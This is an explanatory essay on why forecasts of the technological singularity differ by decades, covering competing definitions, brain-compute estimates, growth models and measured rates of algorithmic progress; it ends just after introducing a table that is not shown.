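# Could the date of the technological singularity be off by decades, and would it matter?

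## What is being dated when someone dates the singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Since the 1960s, writers have predicted its date from trends in computer hardware, software, economic growth and research on artificial intelligence (AI). Their predictions differ by decades, partly because they disagree about technology and partly because they use the word "singularity" for different events. Two people who agree on everything machines will do and when can therefore still name different years for the singularity.

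The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), credits the term to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who used it in a 1983 opinion article. Earlier, in 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about technical progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history.

### Three events under one name

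The idea of a runaway in machine intelligence is older than Vinge's use of the word "singularity". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He also thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, one built at double the cost would fairly probably be ultraintelligent. On that view, human-level AI and the explosion arrive close together, so a single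 date can serve for both.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defined the event as the creation of any intelligence greater than human. He listed four routes to it: computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He called it a singularity because it is the point "where our models must be discarded", after which minds that people cannot understand will drive events and people will no longer be able to foresee them. A forecast about AI alone therefore does not fully cover Vinge's event, which could also come through biology. Vinge knew that enthusiasts had been promising such machines "within thirty years" for thirty years, so he gave calendar years instead, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

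In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that technology advances at an increasing pace because each generation of tools helps people make the next. He estimated that this pace doubles about every decade. In computing, his main example, he calculated that the speed a dollar buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He described the singularity as the stretch of the curve of technological progress that looks vertical to people who have not enhanced their minds. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he called it a "future period" of very rapid change. Because such a period has no sharp beginning, anyone who dates the singularity has to choose one.

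Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), treated the three ideas as separate schools. He argued that their mild forms support each other but their strong forms conflict, in ways that affect dating. Suppose someone describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If Vinge is right, nobody can predict what the minds at work by then will do. If Good is right, the old trend will be too slow, because machines will have taken over the designing. At best, then, one can use a trend line to date the arrival of machines that outdo people. Any later date requires a further assumption about how those machines affect the trend.

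### One forecaster, two dates

Kurzweil's best-known year is of this second sort. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* quotes him as expecting an AI to pass a valid Turing test in 2029 and the singularity to occur in 2045. Passing the test means that a judge who converses with the AI cannot tell it from a person, and Kurzweil equates this with human-level intelligence. The Hungarian news site ma.hu reported in September 2026 that he still held to both dates (*2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*).

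Both dates come from the same forecast by Kurzweil, so the sixteen years between them don't reflect a dispute about technology. He uses "singularity" only for a later and larger event, in which people merge with their machines. According to a summary of his 2005 book by AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on AI forecasts, he ruled out the early 2030s because human intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough. He chose the 2040s because he expects that the computing capacity built in a single year will by then be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

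Under Vinge's definition, Kurzweil's expectations would put the singularity around 2030. Penguin, the publisher, writes in its description of his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer* that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and become superintelligent during the 2030s. Kurzweil does not always keep the meanings separate. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he describes 2045 as the time when people no longer control AI and cannot imagine what will happen, which is close to Vinge's definition, but in 2001 he had insisted that people can say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

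The predicted event can also change while the year stays the same. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a text published by the University of Southern California, quotes Kurzweil as saying that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold. In the publisher's text, the gain by 2045 is a millionfold. For a quantity that doubles every year, that thousandfold difference equals about ten years of growth. It would be unwise to rely heavily on this figure, because nobody has a scale on which one mind is a million times as intelligent as another. Chalmers concedes that his own argument needs a measure of intelligence that allows comparisons between systems, and for most purposes he simply assumes one exists.

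Many forecasters avoid the word singularity and instead date artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at human level. This only partly removes the ambiguity, because they require different levels of ability. Kurzweil's milestone for 2029, for example, is passing a conversation test, but in the Californian text he describes it as being able to "do everything that any human being can do", which is harder. Good's intelligence explosion can also mean different things. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by better software alone, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. Of these steps, training a new model takes the least time and building a chip factory the most. If the explosion needs the factories, it will come later and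 run more slowly.

### What forecasters count

Nobody can directly measure how far away any of these events is, so forecasters track something they can count and choose a level of it to stand for the event.

The most basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Engineers measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second, and the work of training an AI model (adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well) in total FLOP. Because the figures are so large, people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Vinge reports that at a 1992 workshop, some participants thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of the human brain, while others suspected a gap of up to ten. Three and ten differ by seven orders of magnitude, a factor of ten million. At one doubling a year, one order of magnitude takes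 about 3.3 years and seven take about 23.

Raw computation does not account for improvements in algorithms. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. Effective compute is the computation available multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a laboratory acquires ten times as much computing power and, in the same period, finds methods that need only a quarter of the computation for the same performance, its effective compute grows fortyfold.

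A time horizon measures what the finished system can do. It is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take such a person an hour. Here too somebody has to choose the level that counts. Going from one hour to a working month of 170 hours takes a little over seven doublings, and going from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about eleven. If the horizon doubled every six months, choosing the year instead of the month would make the date less than two years later.

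### Two kinds of growth

How far such choices move a date depends on the shape of the curve. In exponential growth a quantity grows in proportion to its size, and every doubling takes equally long. In hyperbolic growth the rate rises faster than the size does, doublings take less and less time, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the difference in two equations. Let A be the capability of an AI system and k a constant. Then

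dA/dt = kA

gives exponential growth, while

dA/dt = kAᵖ, with p greater than 1,

gives hyperbolic growth.

An argument that Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff shows how the hyperbolic case might come about. Suppose computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and human-level AIs running on those computers take over the designing. After the first doubling, they think twice as fast and finish the next two years' work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and the infinite series adds up to four years. The table compares this with a quantity that keeps doubling every two years.

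| Years elapsed | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite |
| 8 | 16 | no value |

The columns hardly differ during the first two years, so a forecaster with only that data would struggle to tell which curve was right. After that they diverge quickly. The exponential column contains no special date. It yields a year only when someone names a threshold, and it reaches a level of 1,000 more than six years after a level of 100. The hyperbolic curve reaches the same two levels about thirteen days apart. Its date depends instead on the early rate of growth. If the first doubling takes four years instead of two, the curve reaches infinity at year eight instead of year four.

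Only the hyperbolic curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes its infinity literally. He reads the date in the formula as a time before which something outside the model must take over. Chalmers points to the laws of physics as a limit. Kurzweil held that growth rates would stay finite. He claimed to see a double exponential, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Ord shows that such a curve outgrows every ordinary exponential but does not reach infinity on any date. Kurzweil's date of 2045 therefore depends on a threshold he chose.

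### Medians, tails and a forecast without a year

When a careful forecaster gives a single year, it is usually a median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The median does not show how the rest of the probability is spread. An event that has not happened yet cannot come earlier than now, but it can come very late or never, so the spread usually has a long tail on the late side. Forecasters prefer the median to the average because of this tail. A small chance of the year 5000 would make the average centuries later, and a small chance of "never" would make it impossible to calculate.

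The early statements fit this language fairly well. Good's "more probable than not" puts his median before the end of the twentieth century and leaves up to half the probability for later. Vinge gave a range, 2005 to 2030, but no median.

A date can be off by decades whether the event falls outside the forecaster's stated range or within it. If a forecaster gives a median of 2045 and is 80 per cent sure that the event will fall between 2035 and 2060, but it comes in 2080, either the range was too narrow or the forecaster was unlucky. A second forecaster with the same median but an 80 per cent range of 2030 to 2110 has also missed by thirty-five years, but the event fell within that range, and anyone who planned for the whole range was ready for it. The median may still have been poor if the evidence at the time pointed to a later year, though a single outcome cannot settle whether it was.

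Chalmers argued for the singularity without predicting a year. He distinguished AI at human level from AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and AI++, which exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His premises are that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to prevent the research. One of his arguments for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and a close emulation would be an AI. None of this requires a trend in computing to continue at any particular speed, so an error of fifty years, which would refute most dated forecasts, would not affect the argument.

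"Within centuries" gives little help to someone who wants to know whether they will live to see superintelligence. Prinz (2013), replying to Chalmers, took the phrase to mean that no one now living will. But the phrase sets only an outer limit, and Chalmers chose it out of caution. He would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, or before about 2040, but he gave it a somewhat better than even chance of arriving before 2100. His median therefore fell between those dates, with nearly half the probability left for after 2100 or never, and his premises allow some further decades between human-level AI and AI++.

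## How many years does a wrong estimate of the required hardware cost?

Unlike Chalmers, Kurzweil calculated his year, so anyone can redo the calculation with other numbers. He used an estimate of the human brain's computing power, a forecast of the price of computing power, and a decision about how many brains' worth of machinery amounts to a singularity. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of thousands, but Kurzweil argues that exponential growth soon makes up for even a very large error in this number. His arithmetic is sound, but he treats the growth rate as known, and an error in that rate can shift the date by far more years.

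### From one brain to 2045

Kurzweil measures both machines and brains in calculations per second, which are roughly equivalent to FLOP per second. To estimate the brain's figure, he mostly takes a part whose work engineers have already imitated in software and scales up the computation needed. The roboticist Hans Moravec had done this with the retina. He estimated that its image-processing layer detects edges and movements ten million times a second. From his experience of building robot vision, he also estimated that a computer needs about 100 instructions to match each detection, or a billion instructions a second in total. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that layer, so it should need roughly 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) instructions a second.

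Kurzweil used a simulation of part of the cerebellum to estimate that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ calculations per second. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that his estimates ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶, and that he used the highest to be conservative, since a higher requirement makes the date later. In 2001 he had reached a similar number, 2 × 10¹⁶, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, he adds that simulating the finer workings of every neuron would take about 10¹⁹, but he thinks a machine can do what the brain does without them. At 10¹⁶ per brain, the total for ten billion people is 10²⁶.

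The table follows the reconstruction of his remaining steps in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015).

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| World spending on computing in a year | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Capacity built in that year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Multiple of all human brains | 1 | 1 billion |

A trillion dollars (10¹²) is a billion times $1,000, so the third row is the first multiplied by a billion. In the early 2030s, each year's new machines would match all living human brains, and by the mid-2040s they would exceed them by the factor of a billion that Kurzweil requires for the singularity.

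Between the two columns, the computing power that $1,000 buys rises by nine orders of magnitude in at most about fifteen years. That is fourfold a year or more, which is faster than Kurzweil's own formula allows. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he fits this curve to the machines of the twentieth century, with S standing for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

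The yearly growth factor in his formula is about 1.8 in 2000 and 2.8 in the late 2040s. The formula reaches the threshold of 10²⁶ for $1,000 around 2049, about four years after the date he announced.

### How wrong the brain estimate could be

No one can measure the brain's computing power directly. Neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, so researchers have to decide which events in a brain count as operations. They could count one FLOP each time a neuron might fire, or count all the FLOP needed to model a living cell accurately. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second and holds that the question has no canonical answer. The estimate rises by orders of magnitude as one adds the processing in a neuron's branches and then the slower chemical signals.

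In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer. The one he trusts most adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Using this method, he finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible. He gives less weight to the second method, scaling up from one region as Moravec and Kurzweil did, partly because a region such as the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. The third calculates an upper bound from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information. The fourth, which he discusses only briefly, starts from the amount of information that moves around the brain.

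Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. He asks readers to treat these numbers as tentative and warns that the experts he spoke to may have favoured low ones. He estimates what would be enough, and an efficient program might need less because it would not have to work as the brain does.

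Other researchers have since built on this review, so their figures do not independently confirm it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, multiplies Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ by about thirty on the grounds that the brain is very efficient, and allows for an error of a factor of 100 in either direction. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) cites the review as support for a range from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹. Carlsmith himself considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough and unlikely that more than 10²¹ is needed, so this range makes the evidence look more pessimistic than his own summary does.

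Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ lies within most of these ranges. It is ten times too high if the correct figure is 10¹⁵, and 100,000 times too low if it is 10²¹.

### What such an error costs

The cost in years follows from the definition of exponential growth. Suppose a fixed sum buys computing power C₀ today, and that this grows by a factor g every year. After t years the sum buys

C(t) = C₀gᵗ.

The hardware is sufficient when C(t) equals the requirement R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the wait T:

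T = log(R/C₀) / log g.

Now suppose the true requirement is k times R. Since log(kR/C₀) equals log k + log(R/C₀), the wait becomes

T + log k / log g.

The date therefore moves by log k / log g years. This shift doesn't depend on today's capacity or the original estimate, so it is the same whether the first forecast was for five years ahead or fifty. If the estimate was too high, k is less than 1 and its logarithm is negative, so the date comes earlier. The table gives the shift in years.

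| True requirement divided by the estimate (k) | g = 1.5 | g = 2 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 23 | 13 | 4 |
| 1 million | 34 | 20 | 6 |
| 1 billion | 51 | 30 | 9 |

The range Carlsmith finds plausible spans a factor of 10,000. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, moving from one end to the other shifts the date by thirteen years. Raising the estimate from Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ to 10²¹ delays the date by about seventeen years at the same rate, or twenty-eight if computing power per dollar grows by half each year.

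Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that estimates of the brain's computing capacity that are orders of magnitude higher or lower "only shift the prediction by a relatively small number of years", and he equated a factor of 100 with about six years. In 2005 he put the delay at about eight years if his estimate was a thousand times too low, fifteen years if it was a million times too low, and twenty-one if it was a billion times too low.

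These delays are shorter than those in the column for g = 2 because Kurzweil expects the doubling time itself to keep shrinking. A factor of a thousand is ten doublings, which would take ten years at one a year, but he took off two years for the acceleration. For a factor of a billion, the acceleration shortens the delay by nine years. The milestones in his 2001 essay reflect the same assumption. The price of one brain's capacity falls 100,000-fold in fourteen years, from $1,000 in 2023 to one cent in 2037. For the capacity of the whole human race, the same fall takes ten years, from 2049 to 2059.

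Whether a billionfold error shifts the date by "a relatively small number of years" therefore depends on g. The shift is nine years if capacity grows tenfold a year, twenty-one on Kurzweil's accelerating curve, and fifty-one if g = 1.5.

### Errors in the growth rate

The formula for the wait divides by log g, so an error in the growth rate multiplies the whole wait, while an error in the requirement only adds a fixed number of years. If the hardware has to improve by twelve orders of magnitude, the wait is 68 years at g = 1.5, 40 years at g = 2 and 12 years at g = 10. Someone who expects a yearly doubling but gets 50% growth waits 1.7 times as long as planned, which adds three and a half years to a five-year forecast and twenty-eight years to a forty-year forecast. The two rates are hard to tell apart from a year or two of noisy prices.

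An early forecast by Kurzweil shows how sensitive the date is to the assumed rate of hardware growth. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he assumed that the number of computing elements and the speed of each would both double every 18 months, which together multiply capacity by four in that time and by about 1,000 every seven and a half years. He concluded that a personal computer built as a neural network would match the brain in about 20 years, in 2012. With only one of the two doublings, the wait would have been twice as long and the date 2032. By 2001 he had moved the year in which $1,000 buys one brain's capacity to 2023, although his figure for the brain was still 2 × 10¹⁶.

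The 2045 date is at least as sensitive to the growth rate. In its last stage, the computing power that $1,000 buys grows by nine orders of magnitude between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. Even with the estimate of the brain unchanged, if that power only doubled every year, this stage would take thirty years and end in the early 2060s. If it grew by 50% a year, the stage would end after 2080.

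Kurzweil does have an argument for expecting growth to speed up. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the power of computers V is proportional to W, the accumulated knowledge of how to build them. Knowledge grows in proportion to that power multiplied by N, the resources that people devote to computing:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂NV.

If N is constant, W grows as an ordinary exponential. If N also grows exponentially, the growth rate of W rises with it, producing the double exponential he claims to see in the data. The acceleration therefore depends on people devoting ever more resources to computing. But his calculation of 2045 assumes that spending stays at a trillion dollars a year from 2030 onwards. He considers that figure cautious, although in his model constant resources would mean a constant growth rate, and the last stage requires fast growth.

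Prices can partly test Kurzweil's formula, which gives about 10¹⁵ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2020. That year, Carlsmith cited a processor that ran at about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and cost about $10,000, which is 10¹³ FLOP per second for $1,000. If a calculation and a FLOP are equivalent, hardware was behind the formula by a factor of 100. If hardware fell behind once and then resumed the predicted trend, the delay is about six years, the time Kurzweil allows for a hundredfold improvement. If the growth rate is lower than he assumed, the gap will keep widening. One price is not enough to tell which of these has happened.

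### Why a billion?

Kurzweil's multiplier of a billion affects the date in the same way as the brain estimate. With a yearly doubling, a multiplier of a million would make the date ten years earlier, and a multiplier of a trillion would make it ten years later. No experiment could establish the right multiplier, though better neuroscience could narrow the range of estimates for the brain.

AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil never justifies his billionfold threshold. If the machines added each year in the early 2030s are as capable as all of humanity, it is unclear why they would not already transform society profoundly, or why that would take a billion times as much capability. AI Impacts suggests that the threshold might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should have happened. On that reading, 2045 is the latest date for the singularity, and the same data are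 compatible with one more than ten years earlier.

Another objection from AI Impacts makes little difference to the date. Kurzweil compares the capacity that industry builds in one year with the capacity of all living brains, but those brains accumulated over a lifetime, so the fair comparison is with all the machines in use. AI Impacts thinks yearly output and the total in use are probably similar if hardware lasts only a few years. Even if hardware lasts forever, the date shifts only slightly under the rule. When production doubles every year, all earlier years together have produced about as much as the current one, so the total in use is twice the yearly output and reaches any given threshold one year sooner. If production grows by half each year, the total is three times the yearly output and reaches the threshold 2.7 years sooner.

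### When the rule fails

The rule holds only while capacity keeps growing at the rate g. Kurzweil accepts that each particular technology levels off, and in 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. He argued that a new technology had taken over at least four times before and that three-dimensional circuits would do so next. *The Singularity Is Near* contains many more examples of exponential growth, but according to *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, he seems to have cherry-picked them and leaves out technologies that broke the pattern. Readers who commented on the review suggested aircraft speed, nuclear power and drug discovery. These cases are stronger evidence against a law for all technology than against a trend in computing, for which he has a century of data. Even so, if computing power levelled off just short of the estimated requirement, a tenfold error in the brain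 estimate would determine whether computers ever reached the true requirement.

The rule also assumes that hardware limits progress in AI. Moravec, whom Carlsmith quotes, thought computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". Yet by 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars, ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. That is above the range Carlsmith finds plausible for a brain, but nobody could make it do what a brain does.

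Some of what was missing may still have been other kinds of hardware. A computer also needs enough memory and must move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy, and a count of FLOP leaves both out. Training a system can also take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. An estimate of the computation needed to run a mind may therefore greatly understate the amount needed to produce one.

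Software could also determine the date, and Kurzweil himself calls hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition". If programmers do not know what to run on the machine, an estimate of the brain's computing power that is wrong by a factor of a thousand might not change the date by even a year.

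## How much of the date depends on software?

Since at least 2000, critics of Kurzweil have argued that software, not hardware, will determine the date of the singularity. If they are right, the year in which a computer matches the brain's processing power is only the earliest possible date for human-level AI, and the actual date depends on when researchers learn what software to run on it. Software has no natural unit like the FLOP, so the early debate relied on examples and analogies. Researchers can now measure one part of software progress. Their estimates of its rate differ widely, but most are high enough that ordinary software improvement would not delay the date by decades. A missing idea could cause a delay that long, and nobody knows how to measure how close researchers are to finding one.

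### Lanier's laptop and Allen's brake

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier set out the critics' case in *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge in September 2000. He accepted that the computing speed available for a given cost was doubling about every year and a half, but he saw a "reverse Moore's Law" in software. Programs became slower and more bloated until they used up whatever the hardware offered. His new laptop took all night to index its files, though a far slower one had taken about an hour ten years earlier. One reason he gave was that doubling the size of a problem usually much more than doubles the time needed to solve it. Another was that old code piles up in large programs and breaks when anyone changes it. He thought faster chips would not overcome these problems without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

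Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that Lanier had forgotten how bad old software was. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech-recognition program that knew 1,000 words. By 2001, $50 bought one that knew 100,000 and could follow continuous speech. He estimated from forty years of writing software that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubles every year. This concedes a good deal to Lanier, because at those rates a thousandfold improvement takes ten years in hardware and sixty in software. If building a mind had required a thousand times the programming that a team could manage in 2001, it would not have been possible until the 2060s at Kurzweil's own rate.

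He avoided that conclusion because he expected engineers to copy the brain's methods rather than write a mind line by line. They would use neural networks and other self-organising systems, in which complex behaviour could emerge without a programmer specifying it. Lanier had considered a neural network that grows until it has a moment of insight, but dismissed the idea, arguing that "a layer that can change fast also can't change very much".

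Later evidence suggests that each man was right about a different kind of software. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) traces families of conventional algorithms, step-by-step methods for well-defined problems such as sorting a list. In the 1970s, researchers discovered 23 new families and improved 34 per cent of those already known. Both figures fell in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms were already as good as theory allows. Neural networks, on which Kurzweil relied, have improved much faster.

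In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity would not arrive by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument into steps. Getting the software requires people to understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch, and Allen considered all of these unlikely by 2045. His main reason was what he and Greaves called the complexity brake. In a passage reproduced in *The Complexity Brake*, they write that scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories the deeper they go into a natural system.

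*The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) objects that people can scan and simulate a system they do not understand, much as a copyist can reproduce a text in a language he cannot read. Allen's argument partly covers this case. A scan records where the parts of a brain are, but the copy will not work unless engineers also know how each part behaves.

Kurzweil had already given Lanier an argument that bears on whether software will delay the singularity. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but it is so repetitive that he estimated its useful information at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word took up at the time. In 2006 he gave a range of 30 to 100 million. By either estimate, listing the connections of an adult brain would take vastly more information than the genome contains. The genome must therefore describe a process in which partly random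 wiring organises itself as a person encounters the world.

This does limit how complicated the brain's inherited design can be. If some tens of millions of bytes are enough, given the chemistry of a cell and years of experience, the brake cannot keep tightening for ever. But even a short design can take a long time to find. A lock's combination may be only ten digits long, yet a thief may need ten billion tries to open it. To get the brain's design from the genome, researchers would also have to work out how proteins and cells turn the genome into a brain. Kurzweil proposed studying the brain directly, and cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions that process sound. In 2006 Kurzweil expected researchers to work out the principles of all the several hundred regions within about twenty years. Neuroscientists are still far from having done so, though that time has now passed.

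The biologist PZ Myers, in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), complained that Kurzweil had no way to measure how much people know about the brain, how much they need to know, or how quickly they are learning it, so Kurzweil might as well have said five years or fifty. AI Impacts makes much the same complaint about Allen. It argues that even if progress is slow and there is far to go, anyone who claims that people will miss a particular date needs to measure how fast progress is and how much remains to be done.

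### Why a missing idea could bring the date forward

Ignorance about software does not only make the date later. Let H be the year in which hardware becomes sufficient for human-level AI and S the year in which somebody has the right program. AI then arrives in the later of the two years:

T = max(H, S).

If S comes after H, the hardware keeps improving in the meantime. If computing power per dollar grows by a factor g each year, by the year S it exceeds the requirement by a factor of

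g^(S − H).

This surplus is known as a hardware overhang. Suppose hardware becomes sufficient in 2030, the program arrives in 2050, and computing power per dollar doubles every year. Whoever has the program can then run about a million copies for what one would have cost in 2030. The program arrives twenty years later, but people have far less time to adjust to it. Kurzweil expected the computers of the 2040s to be billions of times more powerful than a simulation of the brain requires, so by his figures late software would mean an enormous overhang.

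If H has already passed, the date could be any year from now on. Suppose one idea is missing and researchers have a 3 per cent chance of finding it each year. The median wait is 23 years, but there is a one-in-ten chance of waiting less than four years and the same chance of waiting more than 75. Researchers could not predict either extreme from trends in computing. It is plausible that H has passed, at least for running a mind, because existing machines exceed Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

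H and S are probably not independent, although the overhang argument treats them as if they were. AI researchers find many of their ideas by trial and error, which requires computers. A commenter in the discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that if the price of computation had never fallen, most of the clever algorithms would not exist, because nobody could have afforded the failed experiments behind them. If this is right, researchers tend to find new ideas soon after they can afford the hardware to test them, and a twenty-year overhang is unlikely. The argument is weaker for ideas that need little experiment, or that researchers overlook because a different method is working well.

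### Measuring software by the computation it saves

In 2020, Hernandez and Brown measured algorithmic progress by rebuilding 15 published models and comparing them with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. According to *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, they found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold. It had halved every 16 months, which is faster than the original Moore's law and the opposite of what Lanier had seen on his laptop.

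For language models, the usual figure of about 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Ho and colleagues published in 2024 using models from 2012 to 2023. They start from a formula for the error L that a model makes in predicting text:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), D is the amount of training data, E is the error that remains no matter how large N and D become, and A, B, a and b are constants. Ho and colleagues treat better methods as if they enlarged the model and the data. If each year a parameter counts for m times as much as the year before, and a piece of data for n times as much, a developer can reach the same error a year later with N/m parameters and D/n data. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so it falls by a factor of m × n.

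*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models that took different tests on one scale of capability. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, give its estimate of software progress as about 6x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also makes a more direct check by looking for models that match an earlier capability with less computation. The results range from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x, and the paper describes this method as quite unreliable.

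The estimate of 16x to 60x a year comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of a general index of AI ability, the author drew a line through the models that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and took the slope as a yearly rate. The median slope is 16x, while an average of the same slopes, using weights the author chose by judgement, is about 60x. The author expects perhaps 20x for the following year, with an 80 per cent range of 2x to 200x.

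*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three sources roughly agree on halving times of six to eight months, or about 3x to 4x a year. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that published estimates, including their error bars, range from about 1.1x to 300x a year. Its best guess is 10x, with an 80 per cent range of 2x to 50x.

### Why the estimates disagree

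Part of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task used to measure progress. If the task is easy, early models could do it with a modest amount of extra computation, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little. If it is hard, an early model might not have managed it with any amount of computation, and the measured gain from algorithms becomes almost unlimited. Small samples can also distort the estimate. If a model matches its predecessor one month later with a fifth of the computation, the implied yearly gain is a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. Fitting a formula to many models avoids such results but requires assumptions, for example that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI reports a criticism by Parker Whitfill that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of Epoch's own estimates.

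The rates also cover different kinds of improvement. The 3x figure concerns pre-training, the first, general stage of a language model's training. MIRI's figure includes the later stages, which have improved quickly, and it measures catch-up, which is the fall in the computation developers need to reproduce an ability that another model already has. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the original training computation. But a developer cannot distil a human-level AI that nobody has built, so a catch-up rate probably overstates the speed of progress towards the first one. Distillation is unlikely to fully explain the fast catch-up, because some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress.

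Much of the measured software progress may come from scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, it exceeds 20,000-fold. A single invention can therefore look like years of steady software progress as laboratories build larger models. However, the experiments stopped below 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

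The table shows how the choice of rate changes the number of years needed to increase effective compute a millionfold, a gap chosen only for illustration. In the middle column, computing power grows 3.75-fold a year, based on estimates by Genewein and colleagues that computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year and investment grows 2.5-fold. In the last column, computing power stays constant.

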